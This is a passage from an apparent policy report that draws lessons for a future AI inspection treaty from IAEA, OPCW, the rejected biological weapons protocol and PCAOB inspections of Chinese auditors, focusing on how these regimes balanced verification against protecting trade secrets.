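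On 18 October the IAEA accepted Brazil's restrictions for a trial visit. Three inspectors went in the next day to see whether they could do their work within those limits, according to Dawn's *UN experts inspect Brazilian N-plant* (2004). They reportedly saw the pipes and valves but not other parts of the centrifuges. Arms Control Today's *Brazil, IAEA Reach Inspection Agreement* (2005) and the Los Angeles Times' *Brazil, IAEA Reportedly Reach Pact* report that inspectors returned in mid-November to check the plant's design. Later that month an IAEA spokeswoman told the Los Angeles Times that the agency was still assessing the inspection plan, but the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Brazil's Nuclear Ambitions* dates the agreement to November 2004.

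The published terms come from the trade press, not the agency. Squassoni and Fite write that Brazil could "apparently" keep the bearings covered in the first module of four cascades but had to redesign the casings for later modules, presumably so that the casings themselves would hide the secret parts. The agency would add seals or surveillance where uranium enters and leaves the cascades. If this account is right, Brazil kept its bearings secret and inspectors could see the piping, which was what they most needed to see. IAEA officials were reportedly confident that the plan was adequate.

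The Wisconsin Project's *Brazil's Nuclear Puzzle* says Brazil was more likely hiding where its centrifuges came from than protecting a trade secret. In 1996 Brazil had arrested Karl-Heinz Schaab, a former employee of a German firm that developed centrifuges for Urenco. German authorities wanted to prosecute him for selling blueprints to Iraq, and the Wisconsin Project, an American group that tracks the spread of weapons technology, says there is evidence that he helped Brazil too. Campos insisted that the technology was entirely Brazilian. The screens would have served either purpose, and inspectors who agreed not to look behind them could not settle the question. An AI developer that had secretly trained its model on a competitor's outputs would likewise have a reason to call its training data a trade secret.

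### The agency's record on confidentiality

A safeguards protocol published by the UK government (2024) requires the IAEA to "take every precaution to protect commercial, technological and industrial secrets". Outsiders cannot easily judge how well the agency has done this, because an operator whose design leaked through an inspector might choose not to disclose the leak.

At least one internal document did get out. Squassoni and Fite report that European legislators leaked a memorandum by Bruno Pellaud, then the agency's deputy director-general for safeguards, about his negotiations with Euratom and the agency's trouble using new verification technology at Urenco's plants. The leak breached confidentiality, but Squassoni and Fite do not suggest that it revealed a centrifuge design. In the Schaab case, the alleged source of the blueprints was a former employee of the industry, not an inspector.

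Even if the IAEA had never leaked a secret, that would be weak evidence that an AI inspectorate could be trusted with code or model weights. The IAEA keeps the most sensitive photographs and drawings at the plants and does not ask for the inner workings of the centrifuges, so it has much less to leak than an inspectorate that held code or weights.

### Does AI have a material balance?

Chip-hours are the nearest equivalent to uranium, because inspectors can compare a site's total with the jobs its operator declares. Several IAEA techniques would be easy to apply to AI, including random checks, sealed reference equipment and declarations that the operator cannot later change.

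Inspectors can reweigh uranium that is still in its cylinders, but a chip that ran a forbidden job last month looks the same as one that sat idle, so the evidence depends on records made at the time. Stealing 25 kilograms of uranium also leaves the plant short by that amount, while copying a model's weights leaves the original in place.

The amount of computing is also a weaker guide to the result than the amount of uranium feed. Better centrifuges can enrich uranium faster and with less electricity, but they can't extract more uranium-235 than the feed contains. There is no known comparable limit on how much ability better training methods can get from a given amount of compute. If improvements halved the compute needed for a given level of ability every year, then after three years a developer could stay just below a limit of 10^25 operations, report its compute accurately, and still train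 a model that would originally have required about 8 × 10^25.

An inspectorate could lower the limit as methods improved, but to set it correctly it would need to know how good the best methods were, and those are among the secrets developers most want to keep. The IAEA has a milder version of this problem with centrifuge capacity, but it can measure the enrichment of the gas instead, and that measurement does not depend on who built the centrifuges. An AI inspectorate would have to test the model, and the score would depend partly on the testers' skill and on whether the developer had given them the right model.

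## Chemical weapons inspections and the trade secrets of industry

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, bans the development, production, stockpiling and use of chemical weapons. Many ingredients of these weapons also go into ordinary products, so the treaty's inspectorate, the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) in The Hague, has to inspect private factories. Most of these factories have nothing to do with weapons, but their recipes, costs and customer lists would interest a competitor.

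The treaty sorts the chemicals it lists into three schedules, roughly by how dangerous they are and how much industry uses them. In Britain, the UK National Authority (UKNA), part of the energy department, deals with the firms. The notice periods below come from UKNA's guide to inspections, *Your company and the Chemical Weapons Convention*, and the numbers come from OPCW's annual report for 2024 (OPCW, 2025).

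| What the site makes | Sites open to inspection | Inspections in 2024 | Minimum notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schedule 1: weapons agents with little or no other use | 28 | 11 | 24 hours before inspectors enter the country |
| Schedule 2: possible weapons ingredients with limited commercial use | 229 | 42 | 48 hours before they reach the site |
| Schedule 3: past weapons or ingredients that industry uses in bulk | 374 | 10 | 120 hours |
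| Other organic chemicals, at plants that could make toxic ones | 4,441 | 137 | 120 hours |

### One inspection from start to finish

Suppose a British factory makes 15 tonnes a year of a Schedule 2 chemical that has an inspection threshold of 10 tonnes. Each year the firm declares to UKNA how much it made and expects to make, and the government passes the declaration on to the OPCW in The Hague. The declaration does not describe the manufacturing process. An OPCW algorithm then picks sites to inspect, giving weight to the apparent risk and the time since the last visit. British Schedule 2 sites can expect inspectors every three or four years.

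When notice arrives, UKNA telephones the firm at once. The inspection team is usually two to four people whom the British government has already accepted. Two UKNA officials and a technical adviser from the defence laboratory at Porton Down meet the team at the airport, check the inspectors' passports and compare their equipment with an approved list. These escorts have 12 hours to get the team to the factory, and they stay with it throughout the visit.

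The visit starts with a briefing by the firm, because the inspectors know little about the plant. They get a room they can lock and seal, so nobody can tamper with their equipment or read their notes. They then walk round the site and may ask to see the control room, laboratories, warehouses and disused buildings. They may also ask to see the first-aid room and fire station, presumably because unusual medicines or safety equipment could mean that the site handles something more toxic than it declares. They can watch staff operate the machinery but may not touch it.

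The inspectors then check the accounts, comparing what came in with what went out, as inspectors do at an enrichment plant. If the factory began the three-year period with an empty store, made 45 tonnes, sold 38, used 5 in other products and lost 1 as waste, 1 tonne should be left. Checking a uranium balance mostly means weighing cylinders, but here the inspectors need production records, invoices and delivery notes, which show who the customers are and how much each one buys. The firm must show them this information on its premises but does not have to let them take copies away.

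Inspections seldom involve sampling. When they do, the firm's own staff collect the samples while the inspectors and escorts watch. The inspection team then checks the samples for listed chemicals, normally on site or nearby. Samples go to an OPCW-approved laboratory only as a last resort and with UKNA's agreement.

A Schedule 2 inspection may last up to 96 hours, and the inspectors have another 24 to write their preliminary report. The firm reads the draft and can point out mistakes and ask for changes where the text reveals sensitive business information. The firm also agrees on the report's secrecy classification with the inspectors. Before the inspectors leave, the escorts check that they have erased their computers' hard drives and are carrying only documents the firm has released.

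A final report usually follows within two weeks. Small errors lead to a request for better information in the next declaration, while serious omissions become an "issue requiring further attention". The most serious finding is an "uncertainty", which means that inspectors lacked the records to balance the accounts or did not see enough of the site to rule out Schedule 1 chemicals. Every member state then learns that the inspected country could not show its compliance, although an uncertainty does not prove a violation.

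### What the Confidentiality Annex protects

The rules on secrets are part of the treaty itself. Paragraph 13 of the OPCW's *Annex on the Protection of Confidential Information* (the Confidentiality Annex) lets the inspected state point out equipment, documents or areas that it considers sensitive and unrelated to the inspection. The state may protect them however it thinks necessary, provided that it still demonstrates compliance. Under paragraph 14, inspectors must work in the least intrusive way that is still effective and timely. They must consider the state's suggestions for protecting secrets at any stage of the visit, but they need not accept them.

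If inspectors see an unrelated secret anyway, they are not allowed to record it. The OPCW's revised confidentiality policy (OPCW, 2017) defines information very broadly and warns that even clothes and personal belongings could carry it. Photographs and plans can stay locked up at the plant, as they do at centrifuge plants.

The policy has three levels of secrecy:

- **Restricted** material would harm a state or firm if it got out. General reports on the results of inspections are an example.
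- **Protected** material could do substantial damage. This level typically covers inspection reports and unpublished information about production processes.
- **Highly Protected** material would do serious damage. Samples, process diagrams and lists of customers with the quantities they buy usually belong here.

In 2024 the organisation added a fourth label, OPCW OFFICIAL, for everything unclassified (Melono, 2024, *Opening Statement to the Twenty-Sixth Annual Meeting of the Confidentiality Commission*).

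A document's confidentiality label determines how people must store and handle it, but not who receives it. Within the secretariat, staff see only what their work requires. But member governments routinely receive each other's declarations, whatever the label, because they need them to judge compliance. A British firm's declaration can therefore reach the governments of its foreign competitors. The firm can accept this because the declaration contains so little information. An AI treaty that copied this rule would have to keep its declarations just as limited.

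The OPCW must give a country at least 30 days' notice before an employee gets access to confidential information about it. Employees sign secrecy agreements that last until five years after they leave, and the annex also forbids them to disclose secrets indefinitely after leaving. Most model weights would lose their commercial value within five years. But the annex does not stop a former inspector from taking a job with a competitor of an inspected company.

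The penalties for breaching confidentiality depend heavily on governments. The OPCW's Director-General must investigate any breach that a member state alleges. He can discipline serving staff, but for former staff the penalties are a written censure, a ban on re-employment and the loss of benefits such as pension money. A rival AI developer could easily pay someone more than those benefits are worth. For a serious breach, the Director-General can also waive the person's legal immunity, after which a national court could try the case.

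The annex exempts the OPCW from liability for breaches by its staff. A member state that is unhappy with an investigation can go to the Confidentiality Commission, a panel of 20 people, four from each of five world regions. The commission tries to mediate and, if that fails, writes a nonbinding report. It can give a binding ruling only when two states in dispute agree to one beforehand. A firm cannot bring a case, so it has to persuade its government to bring one.

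### How a treaty duty becomes a firm's duty

The convention applies to firms through each member's domestic law, which in Britain is the Chemical Weapons Act of 1996. As UKNA explains, prosecutors can charge a firm under section 22 for failing to keep adequate records and under section 25 for denying inspectors sufficient access. The act also makes it a crime, with a few defined exceptions, to disclose without authority information obtained under it, so officials can be prosecuted as well as firms.

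The United States joined the treaty in April 1997, but Congress did not pass the Chemical Weapons Convention Implementation Act until October 1998. The American constitution protects businesses as well as homes against unreasonable searches, so the act requires the government to ask the owner for consent. The owner can refuse without giving a reason, and the government then needs a warrant. For a routine inspection, it can obtain an administrative warrant by showing a judge that the site is subject to inspection under the treaty. If another country has accused the United States of a violation and demanded an inspection, the government needs a criminal search warrant based on probable cause. The accusing country might have to reveal secret intelligence to provide the evidence.

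Two other provisions of the American act are harder to reconcile with the treaty. The act bars sending samples collected in the United States to a laboratory abroad, and it lets the president refuse any inspection that he determines may threaten national security. UKNA tells British firms that member states cannot refuse inspections or sampling, so a president who used this power would probably put the country in breach.

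The rule on samples is less drastic, since the OPCW could still use approved laboratories in the United States, but it makes the results less convincing to others. When the OPCW tested samples from Ukraine in 2024, it sent them to two laboratories that worked independently. With American samples, both laboratories would have to be in the country under inspection. Governments negotiating over AI should expect similar demands, particularly for model weights, which a foreign inspectorate could copy as well as test.

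The treaty deals with multinational companies by tying states' duties to territory. According to the *Article-by-Article Analysis of the Convention*, an American commentary, negotiators could not agree whether a state "controls" a chemical agent developed by a foreign company that the state partly owns, but they could agree on what it means to control a place. Each state is therefore responsible for everything the treaty covers on its territory, whoever owns it, and for anything the state itself owns or possesses elsewhere.

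In the earlier example of a training run involving four states, this rule would require state B to declare the data centre and admit inspectors, even though the developer was in A and a firm from C owned the chips. This would remove much of the legal uncertainty about who had to admit them. However, the rule would not give B the developer's encryption keys, and a developer can move its weights to another country far more easily than a chemical firm can move a factory.

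### Why chemical firms helped to write the rules

The treaty took effect in Britain after what UKNA describes as intensive consultations with the chemical industry. Firms had practical reasons to take part. A ban on chemical weapons would mean little unless inspectors could check the factories capable of making them, so firms had to expect inspections. They also knew better than diplomats what a working plant could tolerate, and rules on how long a visit may last or who fills the sample bottles matter a great deal to a plant manager.

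Firms also stood to lose business if their country stayed out of the treaty, because members may not trade Schedule 1 or Schedule 2 chemicals with non-members. The main American trade body, the Chemical Manufacturers Association, lobbied the Senate to ratify. Its members' reputations could also benefit somewhat, since the industry still sells phosgene, which was used as a poison gas in the First World War, as a raw material for plastics. The pharmaceutical industry responded differently to a later plan for biological weapons inspections, perhaps because its firms had more to lose from a leak.

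AI developers don't face a trade penalty of this kind. Governments could create one by blocking chip sales to countries outside an agreement, or by closing their markets to those countries' models. Developers would then have a reason to help design inspections as well as a reason to lobby against them.

### The record so far

OPCW inspectors carried out 1,923 industrial inspections between 2015 and 2024. They made 241 visits a year until 2019, about 80 a year during the pandemic, and 200 in 2024. At the end of that year, 5,072 sites in 80 countries were open to inspection. At the 2024 rate, inspectors would need five to six years to make as many visits as there are Schedule 2 sites, but more than 32 years to do the same for the large group of other chemical plants.

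None of the 2024 inspections ended in an uncertainty. Eleven raised issues requiring further attention, and in 108 the inspectors recommended that declarations include more information. Three were at plants that should not have been on the list. Inspectors took samples on only six visits. These results mostly reflect paperwork mistakes by firms and governments, which is roughly what one would expect if nearly everyone complied. But the results would look much the same if a violator had left its plant out of the declarations.

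Trade records are messier. Both the exporting and the importing country report their trade in listed chemicals, so the OPCW can compare the two figures. Of the 807 transfers above the reporting threshold in 2023, 567 (70 per cent) did not match. With so many mismatches, a real diversion of chemicals would be hard to pick out, though a mismatch is not evidence of one. An inspectorate that tracked AI chips through customs declarations could have the same problem.

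The record on confidentiality is much less complete. Member states made 10 errors in handling confidential information in 2024, down from 25 the year before, after the OPCW had trained national officials. Hackers frequently target the OPCW's staff, and an intruder got into its headquarters in December 2021. The OPCW does not say whether any company's secrets were lost as a result. No dispute had reached the Confidentiality Commission by May 2016 (OPCW, 2016), and in 2024 its members were still practising on invented cases. The apparent lack of disputes is mildly reassuring, although chemical firms, like centrifuge operators, may prefer to keep quiet about a leak.

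In 2020 the OPCW announced that an inquiry had found two former inspectors in breach of their confidentiality obligations. The breaches concerned the OPCW's investigation of a suspected chemical attack at Douma, in Syria, rather than a factory inspection. The annual report and the lack of cases before the commission do not show how many breaches have been proven since 1997, or how many involved trade secrets.

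The organisation can keep some secrets. Eight countries have declared chemical weapons, and its public report names seven of them. All eight have finished destroying their declared stocks, but the report still calls the eighth "a State Party" because that country asked for its name to be highly protected.

### Managed access and the inspection nobody has requested

Routine inspections cover only sites that a government has declared. If a member suspects another of cheating elsewhere, it can demand a challenge inspection at any site in that country. The inspected state gets only 12 hours' notice, and a larger team than in a routine inspection may then work around the clock for up to 84 hours. The accusing government can send an observer if the inspected state agrees. The accusing government is responsible for keeping whatever the observer learns confidential, but this may not reassure a firm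 with competitors in that government's country.

Managed access is meant to make this tolerable. UKNA lists what a firm may do: remove unrelated papers, cover equipment, log off computers, or let only some of the inspectors into a sensitive area. The firm may also offer random selective access, in which the inspectors choose, for example, which filing cabinets to open, and the firm can blank out unrelated secrets in the documents. If the evidence of a violation is in one of 20 cabinets and the inspectors may choose five, they have a one-in-four chance of opening the right one, provided nobody moved the evidence during the 12 hours' notice.

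Critics object that a violator can use the same covers and blacked-out pages as an honest firm. To prevent this, the rules forbid states to use confidentiality to conceal a violation, and a firm that restricts access must still show that it complies. UKNA also warns firms to use managed access sparingly, because routine use will make inspectors suspicious and lead to more questions. But if the firm's alternative evidence does not convince the inspectors, they can only report that they could not settle the matter. The other governments then have to decide whether the inspected state was hiding a weapon or a trade secret, much as they did over Brazil's centrifuges.

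The critics' case is weaker because they have no example to cite. UKNA's guide says that no member has ever requested or received a challenge inspection, and the OPCW reports no requests in 2024. Britain and some other countries have held practice inspections, but these cannot show how a government with something to hide would behave.

Governments may hold back because an accusation is embarrassing if inspectors find nothing, and because the accused can demand an inspection in return. They did not use the procedure even against Syria. OPCW experts spent a decade trying to resolve gaps in Syria's declaration of its chemical weapons, and throughout 2024 the Syrian government refused to let a separate team of investigators visit relevant locations or meet its representatives. The OPCW considered itself able to establish the full extent of the programme only after that government fell in December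 2024.

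## The biological weapons protocol rejected in 2001

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans the development, production and stockpiling of biological weapons, but it did not create a body to carry out inspections. In January 1995 more than 50 countries began negotiating a protocol, an additional treaty that would send international inspectors into laboratories and drug factories. In July 2001 the United States rejected both the draft and the approach behind it, partly because of the risk to companies' secrets.

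The negotiators took much from the chemical weapons treaty, but biological weapons give inspectors less to look for. Tucker (1998), in *Strengthening the BWC*, explains that chemical weapons are militarily useful only in quantities of many tons, which require a large plant, while a few kilograms of dried anthrax bacteria would make an effective weapon. Growing the bacteria takes essentially the same equipment as making vaccines, antibiotics, beer and yogurt. A factory that makes a vaccine against botulinum toxin has to produce the toxin first and inactivates it only late in the process. An inspector who found a large amount of toxin there would still have to work out what the owner meant to do with it.

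### Declarations, visits and investigations

Under the draft, governments would declare every year the sites on their territory most relevant to the treaty, such as biodefence laboratories and vaccine plants. Several governments surveyed their industries to estimate how many sites they would have to declare. *The US Rejection of the Composite Protocol* (Pearson, Dando and Sims, 2001) reports that Italy counted 40 sites, the five Nordic countries 50 between them, and Canada 30 to 50. It also says that firms would not have to put any trade secrets in the declarations.

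Inspectors would also visit declared sites without any accusation of wrongdoing. They would choose some sites at random, to check the declarations and deter misuse, and visit others to resolve gaps or contradictions in the declarations. In January 1998 Sweden proposed 50 random visits a year, ten for each of five world regions, which is a quarter of the number of industrial inspections the OPCW carried out in 2024.

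A government that suspected a violation could request a challenge investigation at any site, declared or not. The negotiators disagreed about whether the new organisation's executive council should have to vote to block an investigation (a "red light" rule) or vote to approve it (a "green light" rule). If the council had 40 members and decided by a three-quarters majority, the accused state would need 30 votes to stop an investigation under the red light rule, but under the green light rule it would need only 11 members to withhold their support.

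### What the drug industry would accept

The Pharmaceutical Research and Manufacturers of America (PhRMA), the main trade association of American drug companies, endorsed the treaty's goals in 1996. In August 2000 members of its biological weapons committee published a joint paper with members of a working group at the Federation of American Scientists (FAS), which wanted stronger inspections. Klotz, Chevrier and colleagues report in *Implementing the Biological Weapons Convention Protocol in the United States* that both organisations supported annual declarations and challenge investigations, but differed on the details. However, FAS considered visits without an accusation essential, while PhRMA thought that the risk to secrets and reputations outweighed their value.

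Companies preferred inspections that begin with an accusation to routine ones. PhRMA wanted a green-light rule, under which an inspection would go ahead only if a three-quarters majority approved it and the evidence amounted to probable cause. According to Tucker, it assumed that the case against a legitimate drug plant would never meet that test. PhRMA also accepted paperwork, but it opposed routine inspections, the only measure that would have regularly brought inspectors into its members' plants.

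Both organisations wanted managed access to apply to everything inspectors did on a site, and the draft rules for it were nearly identical to those in the chemical treaty. Klotz and colleagues wanted American law to add several protections. A company's site managers, rather than government officials, would decide what inspectors could see. Owners would help write the declarations about their sites, and the government could not submit a declaration without their approval. The government would publish the names of proposed inspectors so that companies could comment on them, and everyone taking part in a visit would sign a confidentiality agreement.

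Letting managers decide made good practical sense because they know which parts of a plant are secret and how else to answer a question. But it would also have let a private company control how much evidence inspectors got about it. The United States would have been responsible for showing its own compliance, and a manager who withheld too much could have left it unable to do so.

### What the companies feared

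Drug companies engineer microbes to produce medicines, and a competitor who obtained a living sample could grow more of it. Tucker reports that the DNA sequences in the microbe that produces human insulin had been valued at more than $1 billion. In a law of November 1999, Congress recognised that a single strain of bacteria can represent a large part of a company's investment, and that losing it during arms control monitoring could cost billions. PhRMA argued that its members therefore had much more to lose than makers of bulk chemicals. Strains resemble model weights in that a thief can copy either one without taking the original, and gets the results of a lot of research with it.

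Companies also worried that a false accusation of making biological weapons could damage their reputations even if inspectors later cleared them. PhRMA feared that hostile governments would request visits to harass American firms or spy on them, perhaps in retaliation for an inspection of the governments' own sites. It expected visits to cost the plants a significant amount, and the regulations needed to put the protocol into effect could also be burdensome.

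A visit by Russian officials to a Pfizer plant in Indiana in February 1994 had already made the industry more wary. The visit was part of an exchange that began in 1991, when American and British officials started visiting laboratories that they linked to the Soviet biological weapons programme, although their hosts kept them out of key areas. The three governments formalised the exchange in 1992. The State Department coordinated the Pfizer visit and handled it poorly. It was a single visit under an arrangement separate from the protocol, but it was the industry's closest experience of what the protocol might bring.

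The US government did little to repair its relationship with the pharmaceutical industry. Chemical companies had advised American negotiators on the chemical weapons treaty from 1978 and later fully supported it, but the White House did not consult PhRMA when developing its new position on the biological weapons protocol in January 1998. Tucker warned at the time that the resulting hostility could prevent the Senate from ratifying a protocol.

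### The government's own secrets

For the first three years of the talks, the American delegation had no agreed position. The departments of Defense, Energy and Commerce wanted less intrusive inspections, which would better protect business secrets and military programmes, including biodefence. The National Security Council, which coordinates policy for the president, wanted more intrusive ones, hoping to catch more violations.

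American officials compromised only when a confrontation with Iraq over weapons inspections made their inaction embarrassing. Their position of January 1998 called for a green-light rule, under which an investigation would go ahead only if a simple majority voted for it. It ruled out random visits but accepted a reasonable number of mandatory visits to clarify declarations. The Pentagon still regarded the convention as essentially unverifiable.

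The Pentagon and the CIA had another reason to object, because inspections could expose their secret biodefence research. Developing defences involves some work with dangerous germs and toxins, which inspectors might mistake for a weapons programme. Inspectors might also learn which attacks the United States could not yet defend against. The agencies would have had these concerns even if every drug company had supported the protocol.

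### The rejection

In spring 2001 Tibor Tóth, the Hungarian ambassador who chaired the talks, replaced a 343-page draft full of disputed passages with a 218-page compromise. At the July session, speakers for more than 50 of the roughly 55 participating states supported it as the basis for an agreement. On 25 July the head of the American delegation, Donald Mahley, rejected the compromise. *Mahley Statement on Biological Weapons Protocol* (Mahley, 2001) says that the compromise text would put national security and confidential business information at risk, and that no changes could fix it. According to *Chemical and biological weapon developments and arms control* (Zanders, Hart and Kuhlau), other governments knew that Washington disliked the text, but few expected it to reject the format of the negotiations as well.

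Mahley argued that inspectors would learn too little about weapons. The United States alone had thousands of potentially relevant sites, perhaps tens of thousands, and they changed often. Governments would declare an almost random selection of such sites, and inspectors would visit a random selection of those, mostly in countries that were unlikely to cheat. If the United States had 10,000 relevant sites and received all ten of the random visits Sweden had proposed for the region, inspectors would see one site in a thousand each year. Another State Department official, Lacey (2001), had told Congress two weeks earlier that detecting violations required national intelligence.

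Mahley also thought that inspectors would learn too much about everything else. A plant's total capacity reveals the size of its market and its potential profit, and the layout of its equipment may show what makes it efficient. To protect such varied and innocent-looking information, a company would have to hide a great deal, and it still could not be sure what the inspectors had inferred from the rest. This secrecy might make other countries suspicious, and the company could answer their accusations only by revealing more.

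Reporters asked Mahley that day whether the drug industry had been behind the decision. *Mahley News Conference on Biological Weapons Protocol* (Mahley, 2001) records that he denied it but agreed that the cost to industry was one component. He objected less to challenge investigations, which he said might have some value if they could target suspicious sites, but he did not think they would be effective within this protocol.

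### Was it a mistake?

Pearson, Dando and Sims, who worked on a University of Bradford project to strengthen the convention, wrote the most detailed reply. They accuse the United States of comparing the draft with perfect verification instead of with the existing convention. Without the protocol, governments had to rely on patchy information exchanges, press reports and intelligence estimates. They could complain to the UN Security Council, but a permanent member could veto any investigation of itself. The protocol would have given governments mandatory declarations and a way to follow up on anything suspicious.

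Pearson and colleagues also dispute the argument about numbers. The draft concentrated on the most relevant sites, and most European countries had only tens of these. The chemical treaty similarly exempts plants that make less than certain amounts. The United States had also successfully asked to declare fewer of its biodefence and production sites, so it had helped create the gaps it now complained about. It had submitted only about 16 of more than 450 working papers, which is hard to reconcile with Mahley's claim that it had repeatedly explained its objections. Barbara Hatch Rosenberg of FAS, who had co-written the joint paper with PhRMA, called rejection a "stunning mistake" in an article for the Arms Control Association.

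The comparison with the convention alone is persuasive in showing that the protocol would have provided more information, but it is less clear that this information would have helped to catch violators. A successful visit to a legitimate vaccine plant would not reveal a secret laboratory elsewhere, and a sophisticated violator might hide illicit production even at a declared site. Pearson and colleagues rate random visits as "good" at deterring violations and investigations as "high", but these ratings are their own judgements, not test results. They were also not neutral, since the Bradford project had published its own proposed texts for a complete protocol.

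UN inspections in Iraq after the 1991 Gulf War provide some evidence that inspectors can find biological weapons programmes. Inspectors checked records and discovered that Iraq could not account for 17 tons of imported material for growing bacteria. Tucker calls this strong circumstantial evidence of large-scale production. However, the Security Council imposed those inspections on a defeated country, and they were much more intrusive than governments would have accepted in a treaty. The inspectors also relied heavily on records, which companies would want to censor.

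### Trial inspections

Practice inspections could have shown how much inspectors would find and how many company secrets they would learn. The 1999 law called for a series of them at industrial sites, both during and after the negotiations. But the executive branch had still not carried out the assessment the law required, according to *Resuscitating the Bioweapons Ban* (2004), published by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank. CSIS therefore asked 14 experts with long experience in the drug and biotechnology industries to design trials. The experts were sceptical of the official view that nobody could verify the convention.

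Under the plan, companies thinking of hosting a trial would first receive a detailed briefing. The inspectors would study public information about the site and adapt their tactics to it before spending five days there. They would tour the plant, examine its collection of strains and take a sample of a finished product. They would then compare documents that should agree, interview managers and production staff, and look into any inconsistencies. For example, a company would have to explain why its plant bought far more nutrients than its declared products needed. Companies could black out confidential data unrelated to the treaty. The trials would start simple and become more demanding.

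The plan is evidence that some industry insiders believed inspectors could do useful work without taking trade secrets. Two of the 14 had been weapons inspectors in Iraq. But the plan alone could not show whether they were right. One test would be to plant signs of a violation in a factory's records and see whether inspectors noticed them despite the blacked-out passages. Specialists from a competing firm could then read the inspectors' notes and say what they had learned from them. AI developers could run the same test with training logs before any government had agreed to a treaty.

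### Industry's share of the blame

PhRMA contributed to the failure. Its demands for managed access helped weaken the proposed inspections, which gave officials more reason to doubt that the inspections would work. But the government went further than the industry had asked. In 2000 PhRMA still supported declarations and challenge investigations, and a year later the government rejected the entire draft.

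Most of the responsibility belongs to the American government, since companies can be expected to resist regulation and governments must decide whether the benefits outweigh the drawbacks. The government mishandled the Pfizer visit, left PhRMA out of its planning and failed to carry out the trials that Congress had asked for. Mahley wrote in 2010 that the protocol was never a priority for senior American leaders, and that government agencies worked out why other countries' proposals would fail but did not put the necessary effort into finding alternatives (quoted in Dando and Whitby, *The Chemical Weapons Convention as a Model for WMD Elimination*, 2024).

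The case also shows that protections strong enough for industry can make inspections look too weak to governments. Dropping random visits, as PhRMA wanted, would have spared companies disruption but removed a check on declarations. Requiring a three-quarters vote would have blocked frivolous accusations, but also some justified ones. As in chemical plants, covers and blacked-out documents could also have helped violators. By 2001 Washington could complain both that the draft revealed too much and that it would catch too few violators, and further protections would have eased the first problem but worsened the second. Vaynman and Volpe describe the same trade-off between inspection and secrecy, but nobody had measured how severe it was in this case.

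The talks collapsed after the American announcement, and the stalemate lasted for two decades. At a review conference in 2022, the United States said it was willing to explore verification measures. The members then created a working group that could discuss compliance, verification and legally binding rules. In 2024, Dando and Whitby thought the convention was unlikely to be strengthened quickly, but expected that it would eventually need declarations, visits and inspections like those in the chemical treaty.

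## American inspection of Chinese audit firms

In 2001 the United States rejected an agreement that would have sent foreign inspectors to its drug plants. Over the next two decades, its own regulator tried to inspect the files of Chinese accounting firms without a treaty or an international inspectorate. China mostly refused until 2022, when it allowed the inspections under the threat that American stock exchanges would delist its companies.

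### What the inspectors read

A company that sells shares to the American public must publish accounts audited by an outside accounting firm. In 2002 Congress created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) to check the auditors' work. The board is a non-profit corporation that can fine or ban audit firms. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American stock markets, supervises it.

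PCAOB inspectors choose some of a firm's audits and read the working papers, the auditors' record of what they checked and found. Suppose a company claims to have $500 million in a bank. Its auditor should have written to the bank and kept the reply. The published audit report would look the same if nobody had written, so an inspector can tell whether the auditor did only by reading the working papers. Those papers may also contain contracts, customer names and staff records that the company would not want a competitor to see.

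The PCAOB inspects firms in more than 50 jurisdictions. According to a notice in the Federal Register (2021), foreign regulators have nearly always cooperated and helped resolve conflicts between their laws and American ones. As of August 2022, only China and Hong Kong did not comply, according to the SEC. The PCAOB (2021) counted 15 audit firms there that had signed audit reports for 191 public companies within 13 months. Together, those companies were worth about $1.9 trillion.

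### Two laws for one set of papers

An accounting firm in Shanghai that audits a Chinese company whose shares trade in New York must register with the PCAOB. The SEC explains that American law forbids unregistered firms to prepare such an audit or take part in it. Once registered, the firm must hand over its working papers on request and make its staff available for questioning.

Several Chinese laws obstructed the inspections. Records of business in China must be kept inside the country, and state-secrets and national security laws limit foreign access to working papers, according to the trade magazine The Accountant. In 2009 the China Securities Regulatory Commission (CSRC), the SEC's counterpart, further restricted American access on national security grounds, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S.-China Auditing Agreement and Issues for Congress* (2022). Since March 2020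 the Securities Law has also barred foreign regulators from gathering evidence in China on their own and barred firms from sending securities documents abroad without permission.

China's state secrets laws are especially awkward for auditors because officials have wide discretion over what counts as a secret. A firm auditing a state-owned company could hardly be sure that a particular contract was safe to send to American inspectors. DLA Piper (2022), a law firm, notes that the Chinese authorities had invoked these laws against the PCAOB.

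The Shanghai firm risks punishment in China if it sends the file, but if it refuses, the PCAOB can cancel its registration, leaving its clients without the auditor they need to stay listed. The cloud firm in the earlier four-state example faced the same choice. American courts don't necessarily accept foreign law as an excuse. In December 2021, in a lawsuit over contaminated medicine, a federal judge in New Jersey upheld an order against a Chinese drugmaker even though the company had cited the state-secrets law.

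American and Chinese regulators signed a memorandum in 2013 and began a pilot inspection in 2016 to try to resolve the dispute, but the PCAOB soon decided that China was not allowing enough access. It later complained that Chinese officials insisted on a cooperative agreement before any inspection, then took positions that made it impossible to complete or carry out such an agreement.

### Article 36 of the Data Security Law

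China's Data Security Law took effect in September 2021, more than a decade into the dispute. Article 36 is a blocking statute that forbids organisations and individuals in China to give data stored there to foreign judicial or law-enforcement bodies without the approval of the responsible Chinese authorities. It is broader than the state-secrets law because it covers even an ordinary invoice, without anyone having to claim that the document is secret.

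The PCAOB punishes firms under American law. An accounting firm could argue that the PCAOB is not a law-enforcement body because it is formally a private corporation, but relying on that argument would risk the firm's business in China.

The article moves the decision about disclosure from the firm to the government. An auditor can truthfully tell the Americans that it has no choice, and the Americans then have to bargain with Beijing. But because the article allows disclosure with approval, Beijing can make a deal without repealing anything. The CSRC said the Data Security Law would continue to govern how information was accessed and transferred under the 2022 agreement. The Congressional Research Service warned that the law limited transfers even from mainland China to Hong Kong, where the American inspectors would work.

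### The threat of delisting

The Holding Foreign Companies Accountable Act, which Congress passed in December 2020, requires the PCAOB to determine whether a foreign government's position prevents it from inspecting audit firms "completely". If so, the SEC identifies the companies that use those firms, and it must ban trading in the shares of any company identified for three consecutive years. The PCAOB made its first finding against China and Hong Kong in December 2021, so the bans could have started in 2024. By 13 December 2022 the SEC had listed 173 companies, including Alibaba, Baidu and JD.com, according to China Briefing's *US Securities Body Gains Full Access to Audit Records*.

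The act mostly avoided the problem of jurisdiction because the United States could close its own market instead of enforcing anything in China. The ban would have applied to the audited companies rather than the Chinese officials who were blocking inspections, which gave some of China's richest companies a reason to want a compromise.

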